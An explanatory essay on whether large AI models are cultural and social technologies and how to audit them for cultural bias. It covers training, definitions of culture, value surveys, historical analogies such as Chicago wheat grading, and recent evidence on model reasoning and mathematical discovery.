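# Large AI models as cultural and social technologies, and what this means for auditing them for cultural bias

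## How language models are made and what "culture" means in this debate

A large model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from very large collections of text, images or both to predict and generate such material. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on such a model. Public argument about these systems is mostly about whether they are intelligent agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) proposed that a large model is a technology more like print or a market than a mind. On that view, its answers are selections from what people have written, and those selections can favour some people's customs, laws and values. This is why people are interested in auditing, which means systematically testing a system's outputs against a stated standard, usually by someone outside the company that built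 it.

Cultural bias in language models raises three separate questions: whether the outputs lean toward particular cultures, what causes the lean, and whether it changes the people who read the outputs. Evidence on one is poor evidence on the others. Answering any of them requires some idea of how developers make the models and some agreement on what "culture" covers, though the agreement is harder to reach.

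### From raw text to an assistant

A language model, the kind of large model that handles text, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives an example: after "The study found that", a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and 3% on "students", and spread the rest thinly over thousands of others. The program picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Chaining the steps gives a probability for any whole text:

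P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, signing as CRS (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, puts the consequence for users briefly: prompting is conditioning. A question typed into a chat box narrows the field to texts that are likely to follow such a question. Few questions match anything in the training data exactly, so the model has to treat different-looking contexts as similar, and this also fixes which differences make no difference. A wedding in Lagos and a wedding in Leeds may end up as the same context.

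The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens, hide each next token in turn, and adjust the network's numbers (the weights) to raise the probability it gives to the true token. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 2.5 when the probability is 8% and about 3.5 when it is 3%. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. Most of the text is web pages. Dolma is a fully public collection of three trillion tokens, and 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web. Commercial developers usually disclose much less about their training data.

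The result is a base model, which continues text. Barolo gave an instruction to two versions of the same small model. The base version treated it as the opening of a document and continued writing, while the assistant version replied. Formatting the request as a dialogue can get a base model to reply too. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic mention an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

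Developers no longer rely on that alone. In post-training they change the weights again, first using example answers and then ratings. For InstructGPT, a well-documented 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators wrote roughly 13,000 example answers, and the model learned to predict them just as it had learned to predict web pages. Annotators also ranked rival answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to make answers that the reward model scored highly more probable.

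*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that about 40 people, mostly English speakers, did the labelling. For the largest model, the two steps took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Yet the labellers preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. These proportions are now out of date. Developers train on millions of examples, many of them synthetic, use other models for some of the rating, and add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A base model and the assistant built from it can still answer the same question quite differently, so a finding about one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

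The assistant is only one part of the product. Barolo notes that ChatGPT adds to the model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before whatever the user types), safety filters and a memory of earlier chats. Many products also fetch documents and paste them into the prompt, a technique called retrieval. Türkoğlu reports a small test in which a system using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia was right about 70% of the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those of 2018. Swapping the copy changed the answers without retraining the part that writes them. An odd answer about marriage law may therefore come from the weights, the company's standing instructions, or a web page the system has just fetched.

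The last step is to draw a token from the distribution. Always taking the most probable token gives dull, repetitive text, and drawing strictly by the probabilities lets in too many unlikely tokens, so most systems adjust the distribution first. The usual control is temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them all to sum to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students". At τ = 0.5 it becomes 7.1 times as likely, and at τ = 2 only 1.6 times, so a low temperature further favours whatever was already most probable. Some developers have removed this control. GPT-5 already had no temperature setting, and Claude 5 Sonnet ignores one if a programmer sends it, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other companies' models. Anyone testing such a model has to ask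 the same question many times and look at the spread of answers.

### What people mean by culture

According to Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, "culture" first meant the way of life of a particular people and has since come to cover values, practices, norms, symbols and tools. Some scholars apply the word to all of human experience, while others think that culture can't be measured. Research on language models has mostly left the word undefined. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined it. In practice, a study's dataset determines what counts as culture. One researcher tests food and drink, another religious practice, another moral values, and each reports a result about culture.

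Three senses of "culture" cause most of the confusion. The first is accumulated knowledge, which people learn, record and pass on so that the next generation need not start again. It includes Pythagoras's theorem as well as lullabies. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) calls this cumulative culture and credits it with the compounding growth of human technology. Farrell and colleagues also use this sense when they write of information that other humans have accumulated.

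A much narrower definition treats culture as values and norms. The phrase "collective programming of the mind", which *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) lists among the common definitions, fits this narrower sense. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) distinguishes values, which are beliefs and goals that people rank by importance, from norms, which are rules that govern behaviour. For example, the belief that parents deserve respect is a value, while the rule against calling them by their first names is a norm.

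Culture can also mean practices and artefacts, such as food, names, clothes, weddings and law. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google Research, sets out a vocabulary of such things. It groups weddings with funerals and festivals but puts laws under norms. For testing, law fits better with practices, because an auditor can look up a statute and mark an answer wrong, but cannot do that with an opinion about divorce.

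A model could describe a Hindu wedding accurately and still answer a questionnaire about marriage like a sample of Americans. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 375 papers, therefore treats knowledge of a culture, behaviour in line with its values, and success at predicting its survey answers as separate capabilities. It warns that improvement in one may not carry over to another. Few researchers check whether it does, since 94% of the papers that proposed a new evaluation method looked at a single capability. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) observes that a benchmark can therefore look cross-cultural while testing only one narrow area, such as national value questionnaires or trivia.

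Arguments about large models can slip from the broad sense of "culture" to the narrower ones. If culture means accumulated knowledge, a model draws on human culture almost by definition. The claim that a model's output favours one society's values or wedding customs is separate and needs its own evidence.

### Country, region and language as stand-ins

Culture is hard to observe, so researchers use proxies that are easier to record. Of the 90 papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues classified, 37 used geographical region, 35 language and 17 both. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same proxies in their later and larger survey, along with nationality and demographic group, and they caution that each captures a different aspect of culture. Language is a practical proxy because, as *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out, every question is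 in some language, whereas the user's beliefs or health system appear only if somebody mentions them. Language and culture depend on each other, but Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) stress in *Toward Cultural Interpretability* that the relation is not fixed.

It is easy to find cases where the stand-ins fail:

- **Language and culture.** A medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.
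- **Country and language.** Colonial powers drew the border between Nigeria and Niger through the middle of the Hausa-speaking communities, as Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues recount in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024).
- **Country and culture.** One Indonesian study that Adilazuarda and colleagues cite confined itself to the Jakarta region, because its authors found a general culture hard to define even within one country.
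- **Country and region.** The benchmark SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, a choice that *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises. They are three states with three bodies of law.
- **Region and language.** The same critique faults another benchmark for equating Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture". Plenty of Arabic speakers live in Paris or Detroit, and plenty of people in the Middle East speak Persian or Turkish.
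- **Region and culture.** "The West", the usual point of comparison, contains as many different cultural groups as anywhere else.

*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) notes that a single culture can also use several languages. An auditor who switches a prompt from English to Spanish changes the language without specifying a country or culture.

### What "neutral" could mean

Someone who calls a model neutral may mean that its statements are accurate, or that it treats groups alike, so that a Nigerian's question gets as good an answer as a Norwegian's. They may also mean, more strictly, that its answers assume nothing the user did not say.

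A useful answer to the question "How do I plan a wedding?" might tell the reader to set a budget, draw up a guest list, book a venue a year ahead, choose bridesmaids and get a marriage licence from the county clerk. All of this can be correct for a couple in Texas, but the user never mentioned Texas. The answer also assumes that the couple do the planning and that the wedding lasts a day. In India the two families often plan together, and the celebrations can last several days. In France a religious ceremony has no legal effect, and the couple must marry at the town hall. A model's cultural default is the country, norm, law or custom it assumes when the question leaves it open, and this answer contains several. The answer is accurate for some couples but completely fails the strict test.

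Equal treatment is harder to judge. If everyone who asks gets the Texan answer, the model has treated them identically and served them unequally.

Dev and colleagues deal with the strict sense by sorting questions into "culturally laden" and "culturally agnostic" ones. They count "What is a typical breakfast dish?" as laden and a question about the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit as agnostic, though without the words "in Fahrenheit" any answer to the second would have to pick a scale. For laden questions, they want a model to use cues (a place name, the language, a word like "flat", the user's IP address) and, where there are none, to acknowledge the ambiguity and avoid a Western default. This would help a good deal, but a guess from an IP address relies on something the user did not say, and it will be wrong for many migrants and travellers.

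Taken literally, the strict sense is probably impossible to meet, since even "set a budget" assumes a party that costs money. A workable version would require the system to state the assumptions that matter in its answer, or to ask the user first. But asking adds a turn for the user, and a system that asked only people with foreign-sounding names would not treat users equally.

### Measuring values by country

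To study values, researchers often use the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey with questions on beliefs, social attitudes, trust, well-being and more. They ask a model the same questions and measure how closely its answers match those of a given population. They call this closeness cultural alignment. A more demanding test names a country in the prompt and checks whether the model can predict the whole distribution of answers there.

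Many studies also use the scales of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, which score countries on traits such as power distance (how readily people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance. His individualism-collectivism scale runs from societies where people mostly look after themselves and make their own choices to societies where people are expected to put their family or another group first. People at the two ends of this scale would give quite different advice to a woman whose parents dislike her fiancé.

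The standard objection is to giving a whole country one score. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* argues that this treats national borders as cultural ones and oversimplifies identities that overlap and change. Suppose individualism is scored from 0 to 100. If half the people in one country score 20 and half score 80, while everyone in another country scores 50, both countries average 50. A model whose answers score 50 matches both averages but resembles nobody in the first country. A national average is also a weak basis for guessing about one person, because each person belongs to several cultures at once, by religion, profession, class and region. Survey scores are also very thin descriptions, in a sense that Adilazuarda and colleagues borrow from anthropology. A thin description records from outside what a group believes or does,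 while a thick one includes the members' own account of why.

The scores are still useful for showing that a model's answers are far from a population's on many questions, even though averages hide some differences. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* sensibly recommends treating such measures as a partial view. Comparing whole distributions instead of averages also removes the part of the problem that comes from averaging, provided the auditor has asked the model each question enough times to see a distribution.

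## What the claim says and how the argument runs

A survey comparison can show that a model's answers are closer to one country's than to another's, but it doesn't explain why we should expect such a lean. Farrell and colleagues offer the start of an explanation. They group large models with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Each of these condenses what many people have written, known or done into something others can use, and leaves things out in the process. The four authors are a political scientist (Farrell), a developmental psychologist (Gopnik), a statistician (Shalizi) and a sociologist (Evans). Most parts of their argument are older than the article.

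### Imitation and innovation

The psychological part of the argument comes from Gopnik's laboratory. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) separates two ways of gaining knowledge. Imitation passes a skill or belief from one person to another, whether or not the belief is true. Innovation produces new knowledge when somebody tries something, sees what happens and thinks again. Culture needs both, because without discoveries there would be nothing worth copying. Writing and print help people imitate. The paper groups large models with these technologies and calls them imitation engines, because nothing in their training is designed to check a sentence against the world.

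Faithful copying makes learning quick, but it also passes on pointless steps along with useful ones. Children, for example, will reproduce every step of a complicated action, including steps that do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. A model that puts bridesmaids into every wedding plan would be doing much the same.

To test the distinction, the team asked people and models how to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler (which people associate with compasses but doesn't help), a teapot (which has a round base to trace) or a stove. The imitation version of the task asked which object goes best with a compass. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. Each model answered every problem six times, once for each order of the options, because the order affected its choice.

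| | Picked the associated object (imitation) | Picked the object that works (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did better at association than at invention, and the adults did the reverse. This is fairly weak evidence of a difference in kind, though. On invention, GPT-4 scored 67 points above text-davinci-003 and only nine points below the children, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors that could be due to chance.

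The models did worse with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting, but ChatGPT and two Google models did not find it when given the children's observations in words. Some systems cited the team's published papers as sources for their answers, so the test was already in the training data. These systems all date from 2023 or earlier, and whether the claim holds for models that reason, act and make discoveries is a separate question.

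The imitation column matters more for cultural bias, because a model that has learned to associate rulers with compasses has probably also learned to associate white dresses with weddings.

### Card indexes, prices and road numbers

The institutional part of the argument starts with Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and computer science. He thought people can process very little information by themselves and so depend on outside arrangements to do it for them. Farrell's essay *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes Simon's description of business organisations and bureaucracies, like markets, as "vast distributed computers".

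Simon meant this fairly literally. Shalizi, writing as CRS, retells how Simon and Allen Newell first ran their theorem-proving program in January 1956, when the electronic computer they had ordered was late. They gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each card held a subroutine or part of the program's memory, and its holder acted as that component when called on. The group proved the theorems, though nobody holding a card had to understand the proof. Newell and Simon preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", and the name they preferred applies to offices as well as machines.

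Such systems save effort by passing along summaries. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used tin as the example. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. Either way the price goes up, and manufacturers who know nothing about the cause use less tin. They don't need to know which happened, and they couldn't work it out from the price, since both would raise it. The price is what Farrell and colleagues call a lossy representation, one that is incomplete and selective, and from which nobody can recover everything it summarises.

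James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist, studied how states carry out the same operation. His 2010 Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* describes a road in Connecticut between Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and four other nearby towns each have their own Durham Road. The names tell local people where the road goes, but they would be no use to an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls the road Route 77.

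Census takers have the same difficulty with people. When Florence surveyed its population in 1427, only a third of households in the city and a tenth in the countryside gave a second name. Neighbours didn't need one, but tax officials did. Like the name "Route 77", a census category such as "farmer" leaves out most of what neighbours know about a household and keeps what a stranger can use.

Scott also argues that simplifications can change what they describe. Until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count them from the street and the count was a good guide to the size of the house. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, and their health suffered for more than a century. Hayek admired this sort of compression and Scott mostly feared it, but both described giving up detail in order to work at a larger scale.

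### The lossy JPEG

Farrell and colleagues take their third illustration from computing. JPEG is a file format that shrinks photographs by discarding fine detail. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a German construction company that copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all three. To save space, the machine had stored one image for regions that looked alike and reused it for each of them. Because the wrong numbers were legible, the error was harder to notice than a smudge would have been.

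Chiang argues that ChatGPT is like a lossy compression of the web. It keeps statistical regularities, loses most of the exact wording, and fills the gaps with plausible text. Because the text is always fluent, readers can't see where the gaps were.

The floor plan is a better analogy for cultural defaults than the blurry image in Chiang's title. The copier printed one room's area on another because the labels looked alike. Similarly, a model that treats the Lagos and Leeds weddings as alike can give the Lagos couple details from the Leeds wedding, and nothing in the prose will look wrong.

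There are good objections to Chiang's analogy. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, proposes orange juice instead. In this comparison, training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water from juice, and generating text puts randomness back. The result is something people might have written, which is probably closer to how sampling works than a degraded copy is. Chiang also said his analogy would no longer apply once models produced text as good as the text they had learned from, good enough to train their successors. Developers now train on a good deal of synthetic text, so by that standard the analogy no longer applies, at least in part.

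Neither objection addresses how the training material is selected. Juice made from Florida concentrate is still Florida orange juice, and a sharp photograph of Texas doesn't show Kerala. Chiang comes close to this point when he says that users would need to know the JPEG had captured the right sections of the web. Better models reduce the blur, but what they cover still depends on what developers collected and how they used it.

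### The argument in the 2025 article

Put together, the argument of Farrell and colleagues has five premises:

1. People depend on what others have learned. Technologies from writing to internet search have widened access to it, and since about 2000 nearly all of it has been available in digital form.
2. People also depend on markets, elections and bureaucracies, which coordinate millions of strangers by means of lossy summaries.
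3. Large models do both jobs. They summarise the digital record, and they let users rework it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.
4. Their success rests on other people's work, including that of authors, of the annotators who rate answers, and of users who know how to ask.
5. Intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. Large models only sample and generate text and images.

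They conclude that a large model is best understood as a new cultural and social technology.

Shalizi reserves the term "cultural technology" for technologies that change how people hand things down, as writing and sound recording did. Without that restriction the label could be empty, since people hand down every technology, including the plough. The "social" half of the claim rests on an example. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is, on this account, dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the annotators who rated the model's drafts. People see a single helpful character because stories have always used invented characters to pass on information, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

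The premise most open to question is that models summarise. A library catalogue sends the reader to a book with an author and a date, whereas a model returns sentences that nobody wrote, without indicating whose work they draw on. The authors allow for this by adding that models "reorganize and reconstruct" what they summarise, but that makes "summary" so broad that a reader could reasonably find the word misleading.

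Farrell's essay distinguishes this view from "AI as normal technology", the position of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and computers, and expect slow adoption because organisations have to restructure themselves around a new tool. The opposing forecast, *AI 2027*, predicts superhuman systems within a few years. The two sides disagree about how fast change will come and whether machines will pursue aims of their own. Farrell asks how AI rearranges relations among people, which neither side says much about.

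The two views also differ in their precedents. Steam and electricity changed how people lived, but Farrell and colleagues do not count them as cultural or social technologies, because neither passes on or organises what people know. An electric kettle boils water the same way in Lagos and Leeds, and nobody would audit it for cultural bias. Cultural technologies need not have large effects, though. Farrell and colleagues mention Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited.

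### Coarse-graining and the Chicago wheat trade

In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi restated the argument around coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest. Examples include prices, census categories, and the signals macaques exchange to show which of them would win a fight, so that they don't have to fight every time. Farrell and Shalizi ask what any coarse-graining discards and who gains or loses as a result.

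For large models, part of the answer to the question about what gets lost lies in the training. Developers adjust a model to reduce its average error, and an average gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose 95% of the training passages on inheritance concern one legal tradition and 5% concern another. An adjustment that cuts the error by 1 unit on the common passages and adds 10 units on the rare ones changes the average by

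(0.95 × −1) + (0.05 × 10) = −0.45

so training favours it. A larger model has more room to learn both traditions and faces fewer such choices. It still has far fewer examples of the rare one, and it may give no sign that it is on weak ground.

The worked example of who gains is nineteenth-century wheat. William Cronon, in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), describes how Chicago's merchants stopped handling grain in sacks. Grain elevators, tall warehouses with mechanical lifts, could move loose wheat from a railway car to a ship for half a cent a bushel. In St. Louis, where men still carried sacks along the levee, handling cost six to eight cents more. But elevators were cheapest to run when their bins were full, and filling them meant mixing different farmers' wheat.

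The Chicago Board of Trade, a private club of merchants, made that possible in the 1850s by sorting wheat into categories, at first only white winter, red winter and spring. A farmer who delivered a load got a receipt, and whoever held the receipt could exchange it for the same quantity of the same grade. Buyers no longer had to see the wheat, and farmers could not get back the wheat they had delivered.

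These categories left out too much. Before formal grading, four farmers brought the city wheat that ranged from sprouted and dirty to clean and prime, and all four got between 47 and 50 cents a bushel. Farmers therefore had little reason to clean their grain, and Chicago wheat got a bad reputation in the East. From 1857 the Board split spring wheat into three grades, then added "Rejected", and by 1860 it had ten grades for wheat alone. No. 1 white winter wheat had to be "plump, well cleaned and free from other grains", while No. 2 was "sound, but not clean enough for No. 1".

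Finer grades still had cutoffs, and Farrell and Shalizi describe how elevator owners profited from them. Suppose No. 1 wheat may contain up to 2% dirt. An owner buys 100 bushels with 1% dirt at the No. 1 price and 100 bushels with 3% dirt at the lower No. 2 price, mixes them, and sells all 200 bushels, which now contain 2% dirt, as No. 1. One farmer gets nothing extra for wheat cleaner than the standard, the other gets the lower price, and the owner keeps the difference. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how.

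The farmers' loss came from where the lines between grades lay, and did not require dishonest inspectors. Cronon notes that individual inspectors were sometimes dishonest, but that the Board as a whole had no reason to bias the grading, because most members both bought and sold. The Texan wedding plan does harm in the same way even when everyone gets it, so an auditor who looks only for unequal treatment will miss the harm.

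The comparison is limited because the grain grades were easier to inspect than a large model is. A farmer could read the definition of No. 1 white winter and complain about it, and the Board did revise its grades. Nobody wrote down the distinctions a large model ignores, and researchers can recover only some of them from its weights. Outsiders mostly have to infer them from the model's output.

### From "not an agent" to "not neutral"

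Farrell and colleagues contrast their view with one rival, the idea that large models are intelligent agents. They do not discuss the idea that the models are neutral inference engines, meaning devices that draw conclusions from evidence and add no cultural assumptions of their own. Their argument against the first idea does not rule out the second, because whether something is an agent and whether it is neutral are separate questions. A pocket calculator, for example, is not an agent but adds no cultural assumptions, and a judge is an agent who may well bring the assumptions of her class and country to a case.

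A lossy summary produces a cultural default when the records behind it are uneven and the user's question leaves the matter open. Lossiness alone is not enough, since a thermometer reduces the motion of many molecules to a single number and has no cultural leaning. Suppose nine in ten of the wedding texts in a training collection describe American weddings. If a user asks about a wedding without mentioning a country, a model that matched those proportions exactly would give the American answer nine times in ten. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, which favours likely answers, that rises to almost 99%. The minority customs are still in the model, but users will rarely see them unless they ask.

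So the case against neutrality is strong for questions whose answers depend on culture, such as how to address a professor, and weak for arithmetic. Developers can also intervene by balancing the data or training the model to ask which country the user means. Auditors therefore have to test a given model to find out whether it has a default on a given subject, though the theory can help them choose which subjects to test.

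The whole position separates into four claims:

1. **Models summarise human records.** Researchers with access to a model and its training data can partly test this by tracing an answer back to the texts that most influenced it.
2. **The summary carries cultural defaults.** An auditor can put open questions to the model many times and count what it assumes. Finding out where a default came from takes further work on the data and the training.
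3. **These defaults reach users and change them.** Testing this requires people, ideally with a comparison group that does not use the model.
4. **Models are not agents.** The evidence here concerns what systems can do, such as pursuing a goal or revising a belief when the facts change.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A model that always asked which country the user meant would summarise human records without imposing a default. A couple in Jaipur might notice the default and skip the paragraph about bridesmaids. A system with goals of its own could still have learned its social norms from American web pages, so an auditor can check for cultural bias without settling whether models are agents.

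### Weber's worry and Mill's hope

Farrell and colleagues describe two ways large models might affect culture, linking one to Max Weber and the other to John Stuart Mill. Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life deadeningly uniform. Large models might also make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about whatever is most common in their training data. Mill thought that trade would bring people into contact with other ways of living and make them less inclined to fight. Large models might broaden culture by finding connections across bodies of writing that no single person could read. Farrell and colleagues suggest building groups of models with different perspectives that debate one another, and systems whose range of answers matches the diversity of human societies.

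The paper describes the pull toward the common case as intrinsic to the models, while gains in diversity depend on developers designing for them. Its argument therefore implies that Weber's outcome is more likely unless developers do so.

Both could also happen at once. A cook in Leeds asks for something new to do with lentils and gets a Keralan recipe she would never have come across, so her cooking becomes more varied. If a million other cooks ask the same question and get the same recipe, each one's cooking may become more varied while the country's cooking as a whole becomes less so. A study that follows individuals would then support Mill, while one that compares them with each other would support Weber.

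## Does the claim survive models that reason, act and discover?

Of the four claims, the denial that models are agents has held up worst. Farrell and colleagues published it in March 2025, and fourteen months later an OpenAI model settled a mathematical question that had been open since 1946. The denial has two parts that need separate tests. One is that a model has no beliefs or goals of its own. The other is that a model can pass on knowledge but can't add to it, an idea that comes from Gopnik's work on children.

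### What the authors said

In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power "won't change this". They attributed hallucinations, the fluent false statements that models produce, to the systems having "no conception of truth and falsity". They saw no reason in principle why a future artificial system could not find things out, since human brains do, but they thought every existing attempt was very far from doing so.

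Shalizi, writing as CRS, more bluntly denied that models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does. He argued that telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He borrowed Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with them, and intellect, which is what intelligent people leave behind for others to use. Barzun's example of intellect is the alphabet, which millions of people learn but could never have invented. In Shalizi's view, models offer a huge stock of intellect but no intelligence.

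Shalizi, Farrell and Gopnik changed their position little in 2026. In March, Shalizi's *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) still presented generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis". In May, he and Farrell granted in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that engineers can get language models to produce texts that "loosely approximate human reasoning", but called it a "category error" to see self-motivated agents in the making. In a talk that the John Templeton Foundation reported early that year, Gopnik said that four-year-olds were "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, grown-ups "not so good" and large models "terrible".

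### A question from 1946

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. Counting neighbours counts each pair twice, so a large grid has about 2n pairs. If the spacing shrinks to a fifth of a unit, each point away from the edge has twelve such neighbours. Four are five steps away along a grid line. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6n pairs. Finer grids can give more pairs, but the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

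Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found a counterexample in May 2026. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, the model was a general-purpose one similar to the model behind ChatGPT, and was not built for this problem. The result was also contrary to what mathematicians expected. Some people have suggested that Erdős's authority had misled them, and an imitation engine should repeat that kind of inherited error.

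In another case from the same spring, Liam Price, an amateur who had not yet started university, gave GPT-5.4 Pro just the statement of a different Erdős problem, about sets of whole numbers that generalise the primes. The model produced a solution, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Nature reports that the strategy surprised specialists, unlike earlier AI solutions. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, AI was better at mathematics than students and worse than professors at the end of 2025, but that ranking was soon out of date.

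So it is wrong to call large models in general "terrible" at innovation. Gopnik has a partial reply in the folktale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from stones and the villagers supply the carrots, onions and chicken. These proofs likewise depend on ingredients that mathematicians supplied. But every human mathematician also depends on other mathematicians' work, and if recombining existing mathematics can settle an eighty-year-old question, then recombination is one of the ways people innovate. Barzun's distinction has the same problem, since the alphabet, unlike these models, has never proved anything.

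A better defence is that mathematics is an unusually favourable test. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* points out that "experiments" in mathematics are cheap, fast and digital, while in the experimental fields it describes, someone or something must mix reagents, grow cells and wait. Gopnik's "blicket detector" test involved learning about a machine by putting blocks on it, whereas a proof requires no physical experiment. When asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explores the external world by itself and revises what it thinks as a result. Her remaining claim is narrower: models discover less well when they have to gather their own evidence from the physical world. That claim could soon be out of date, since prototype "AI scientists" already automate parts of that work.

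### Training that rewards being right

The remark about truth and falsity assumes that training is text prediction. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that this describes base models and that current assistants are nothing like them. Rewarding a model for correct answers to checkable problems does not necessarily give it a concept of truth, but it does treat true and false answers differently in those subjects. Shalizi partly concedes this in a footnote to his 2025 post, where he notes that post-training deliberately moves a model away from the distribution of its training text.

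Some of the best evidence on what this kind of reward does comes from a team that includes Evans, one of the four original authors. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,262 problems to compare two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with ordinary assistants built from the same base models. Another model labelled the working, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human rater's. With the length of the working held constant, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose a question and then answer it, and 21.3 points more likely to switch perspective. On a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." The ordinary model didn't correct itself and got the answer wrong.

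The team also trained small base models on an arithmetic game, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. The models' output began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective, although the training did not reward dialogue. Models first trained on example conversations improved faster than those first trained on monologues. All the models were small, with about three billion weights each, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

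If the form of a model's working affects whether its answer is right, its reasoning is hard to dismiss as mere appearance. But the form that the reward favoured was argument between several voices, which people invented and which appears throughout the training text. The finding weakens the claim that models don't reason but, if anything, supports the claim that they rely on human culture.

Farrell and Shalizi cite contrary evidence. Work by Hägele and colleagues (2026) suggests that models tend to become "hot messes" the longer they reason, and that scaling does not readily fix this. DeLong, in *Agentic AI Is a Bonfire of the Tokens*, attributes the recent gains to developers running the same next-token predictor a hundred or a thousand times instead of once, then comparing, checking and voting on the results.

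Voting, unlike checking, amplifies whichever answer a model already gives most often. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers will be right about 98% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Voting amplifies cultural defaults in the same way, so an assumption that turns up in 60% of single answers would turn up in about 98% of voted ones.

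Checking many attempts can turn up a rare correct answer. If one attempt in a thousand at a proof succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time, and a program that can recognise a valid proof will find it. This is one way a predictor of likely text can arrive at an unlikely strategy. DeLong may well be right about the machinery, but the output need not be more of the same. The people holding Newell and Simon's index cards also proved theorems by following simple rules.

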